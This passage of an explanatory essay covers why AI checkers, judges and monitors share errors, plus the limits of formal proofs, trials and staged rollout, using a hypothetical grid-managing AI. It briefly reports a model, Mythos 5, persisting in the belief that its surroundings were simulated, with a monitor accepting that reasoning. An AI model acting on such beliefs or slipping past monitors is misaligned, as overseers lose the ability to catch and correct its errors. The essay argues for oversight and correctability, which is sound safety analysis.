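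The most common fault was in the test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. The circle through the points can be enormous if they are almost in a line. Ron and colleagues trace many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like an ordinary mistake in geometry.

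Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures by individual programs. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs per million, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each of those inputs.

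### Do different language models make different errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, versus 13% by chance.

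Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A model that grades others by comparing their answers with its own will therefore accept a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. In the experiments, each such judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

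Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. In the example of the two checkers, 60% was how often one was wrong when the other was. Some of the models' agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

A measure called error consistency is closer to what an operator needs. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share their accuracies would produce by chance, then

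$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases by chance. If both are wrong on 6% of cases, they agree on 92%, which gives a *k* of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. *k* would be 0 if the checkers erred independently and 1 if they always erred together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models favoured and how strongly. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

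Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not show that similarity causes the leniency.

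Both studies tested older models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, but results from 2026 on other tasks are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

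Forecasts show how little additional models may contribute. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

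independent ones. For these three models the result is about 1.2. Some of the correlation may be bad luck rather than shared misconceptions, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

### Choosing a checker

A checker from another company can still share many of a model's errors. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model and Google's Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, the highest of any two different models. If two checkers with that consistency each missed 10% of errors, 8% of errors would get past both. A Qwen auditor about a third of the first Qwen model's size shared fewer of its errors than Gemma did. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than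 other pairs when they estimated unknown quantities.

*Three Ceilings* (2026) cites work by Gorecki and Hardt, who found real variety among models. But an operator cannot tell which models differ from the names of the companies that made them. A better method is to test possible checkers on cases with known answers and see which ones fail together. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), giving less weight to judges that depended on one another produced more accurate verdicts than a simple majority vote.

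Testing models in pairs can still fail to show how often all of them miss the same error. Suppose three models each miss 10% of errors, and each pair jointly misses 1%, as independent models would. All three could jointly miss anywhere from 0 to 1% of errors, depending on whether the pairs miss different errors or the same ones. The true rate could therefore be ten times the 0.1% expected under full independence, even though every pair appears independent.

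*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) directly measured how often models all fail on the same problem. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because a few mistakes in the answer key for those 17 problems would change it noticeably.

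A checker can also pick up an error from the system it checks, as when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Operators can reduce this risk by having the checker reach its own conclusion from the evidence before it sees the system's reasoning, but that won't help if both start with the same false belief.

Disagreement between systems is useful even when no one knows which is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its wing flaps and slats and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. Both designs could respond safely to a disagreement without determining which program was right, but neither could respond to a mistake that the two programs shared.

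### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof relies much less on a checker's judgement. Someone writes the statement and its proof in an exact language, and a program tests whether each step follows from the rules. If the grid AI produces a proof that passes this test, it doesn't matter whether the AI is overconfident or whether another model would find its argument persuasive.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 illustrates both the value of such checks and the difficulty of relying on them. An unreleased model produced the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. OpenAI included proofs of many of the results in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that not every manuscript had one. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes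 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two others, and that the company revised 14 more. A proof checker is very good at catching a wrong sign, but only in a formalised argument. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had released ten results, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026).

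Even a complete proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. A proof that the grid AI will never load a line beyond its recorded limit does not rule out an overload if the record is out of date. If engineers require a proof that the AI never energises a line while its "crew present" flag is set, a system in which nothing ever sets the flag would meet the requirement without protecting crews.

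Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with what people meant, which can be hard when an AI wrote the argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof could show whether the formal result was true, but not whether it was the result he cared about.

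A specification can also be checked. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which people wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and compared them before any programming began. Two teams that did this for the grid might find that they disagreed about what counts as reliable service. But if both had measured reliability in customer-minutes, the comparison would not reveal what was wrong with leaving the valley dark.

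### What trials can reveal

Real-world trials can expose false assumptions that neither a proof nor another model would catch. If engineers run a small current through line 12, its temperature will show that the recorded limit is wrong, even if no one suspected it.

A trial reveals only errors that appear at the scale tried. Suppose an AI that manages a power grid first controls an area with 200 household batteries, each of which draws 5 kilowatts. If they all start charging at once, demand rises by 1 megawatt, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary forecasting errors. With 60,000 batteries, the rise is 300 megawatts. The small trial would succeed, but it would provide almost no evidence about what happens when all 60,000 batteries charge at once.

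Rare errors can also go undetected in testing. The worst program in the 1986 experiment failed on 9,656 of a million inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 random tests. Confirming a very low failure rate takes too many tests to be practical. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that running several versions does not avoid this problem, because experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently when failure rates are that low.

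A trial must also measure the right things. A year of successful operation would not expose the damage to the neighbouring region's motors unless someone measured the voltage at the border.

### Christiano's bound on mistakes

Since no amount of training covers everything, an AI will keep learning after people start to use it. In *Handling adversarial errors*, published on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the mistakes it will make while learning. Often nobody can predict when these mistakes will happen, but it is possible to prove that there won't be too many in total.

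A simple case from learning theory shows how. Suppose the grid AI has 1,000 possible models of when a line will overload, one of which is always right. Each time, it predicts whatever most of the remaining models predict. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of those models were wrong, and the AI discards them. After *m* mistakes, at most 1,000/2ᵐ models remain. The right one always survives, so

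$$\frac{1000}{2^m} \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad m \le \log_2 1000 \approx 9.97.$$

The AI can make at most nine mistakes, however long it runs. This limit holds only if the right model is on the list, so it gives no protection against a conceptual error.

The AI must also find out when it was wrong and keep learning. Christiano points out that if people review a random 1% of decisions, one mistake in the mathematical sense corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, because on average 99 pass before a reviewer sees one. If developers freeze a system after training, there is no bound on its errors, and it may repeat the same one indefinitely.

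His example is an AI asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. People check its answer by asking the same question about each half of the range and seeing whether the answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random, split it again, and continue until they reach a single number, which they check by hand. If the AI wrongly counts 1 as prime and is right about every other number, its answers will all be consistent even though its answer for the full range is wrong. The check exposes the error only if it ends at 1, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000.

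Christiano concludes that people need a way to direct feedback to the cases most likely to be surprising. He also wants systems that can withstand a few errors at the worst possible moment. One of his examples, which he considered outlandish, is an AI that behaves strangely because it believes it is in a simulation that will end soon. When the world carries on, the AI learns that it was wrong, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Mythos 5 persisted in a similar belief, which shows how much this correction depends on the system not explaining away the feedback.

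Bounding the number of mistakes is useful if people can recover from each one. If the grid AI makes at most nine mistakes and none costs more than £1 million, the total loss is at most £9 million. But the bound doesn't account for how severe each mistake is. If each of the nine had an independent 5% chance of doing irrecoverable damage, the chance that at least one did would be 37%. Faster learning reduces the number of mistakes, but the first could still do irrecoverable damage, so something else must limit the damage any single mistake can do.

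### Limiting the damage from one mistake

The mildest precaution is for a system to decline tasks it is unsure about. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a rule for handing a decision to a person whenever the AI's confidence is lower than the person's expected accuracy. If the grid's engineers are right 85% of the time, the AI would pass them every decision it was less than 85% confident about. This helps when the system has doubts, but it may be 99% confident when it makes an unforeseen error.

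A preference for reversible actions does not depend on the system's noticing the particular error. Suppose the grid AI can relieve a line in two ways. Rerouting the current saves £8,000, and if that turns out to be a mistake, undoing it costs £5,000. Overloading a transformer saves £10,000, but if that is a mistake it destroys a £1 million machine. If both options have the same probability *q* of being a mistake, overloading the transformer is better only if

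$$10{,}000(1-q) - 1{,}000{,}000q > 8{,}000(1-q) - 5{,}000q,$$

which requires *q* to be below about 0.2%. An AI whose confident decisions turn out wrong 1% of the time should reroute the current, even if it can see nothing wrong with the other plan. It can still be mistaken about what is reversible, of course. It could have reversed any of the switching operations that wore out the neighbours' motors, but not the wear.

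Operators can also widen the AI's powers in stages. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of appearing in any one region in a month. If the AI runs one region for a month, then ten, then 100, there is an 89% chance that the flaw appears before the AI takes over all 1,000. In that case, the flaw would affect at most 100 regions at once, and the others could send help. Each stage must last long enough for problems to emerge, and someone must be willing to withdraw the AI's powers. As with the household batteries, a flaw that appears only when several hundred regions act together would not appear until the last stage.

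### Keeping people able to correct the system

If the other precautions fail, people need to be able to stop the system and change it. The best argument for this holds even if people are no wiser than the AI. Suppose that of 100 orders to stop, 95 are needless and each wastes one unit of work, while the other five each stop a flawed plan that would have lost 1,000 units. Obeying every order loses 95 units, and ignoring every order loses 5,000. Obeying only the five that matter would be better still, but if the AI's aims or concepts are flawed, the orders it most needs to obey may look needless to it.

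This gives designers a good reason to build a system that accepts correction. They would have to train it to do so, because intelligence alone would not make it willing. A plain instruction may also work where other information does not, as the operator's note did with Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays.

The operator must also know when to send such a note. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. An engineer who sees only the grid AI's explanation of its plan may approve the same mistake the AI made, so she needs her own readings of the grid. She also needs enough time to act and enough practice to run the grid without the AI.

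### How much risk should a system take?

All of these precautions have drawbacks. If five independent checkers can each veto a plan and each wrongly rejects 5% of sound plans, together they will block 23% of sound plans. Correlated checkers would block fewer sound plans but also let more errors through. Waiting for an engineer slows every decision, and widening powers in stages delays the benefits for the regions that come last.

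A system that never risked an error would do very little, and on a power grid even doing nothing is risky. A railway can turn its signals red because a stationary train is usually safe, but if a grid AI stops whenever two programs disagree, an overloaded line may burn out before the AI restarts. The grid's operators have to decide in advance which fallback is least bad, such as returning control to the engineers or holding the last setting for ten minutes.

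Someone must therefore set a limit on the risk the AI may take. If operators accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a regional blackout each year, and the AI makes 10,000 switching operations a year, each operation can carry a risk of at most about one in ten million. Engineers can estimate how much a stricter limit would reduce savings and delay repairs, but they cannot calculate how many blackouts the savings are worth. That choice should not be left to the AI, because its objective may be wrong, or to the company alone, because households and hospitals would bear much of the harm.

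The right limit also changes as more people use the system. A one-in-1,000 annual risk may be acceptable for one region but not for 1,000 regions whose copies of the AI share a flaw.
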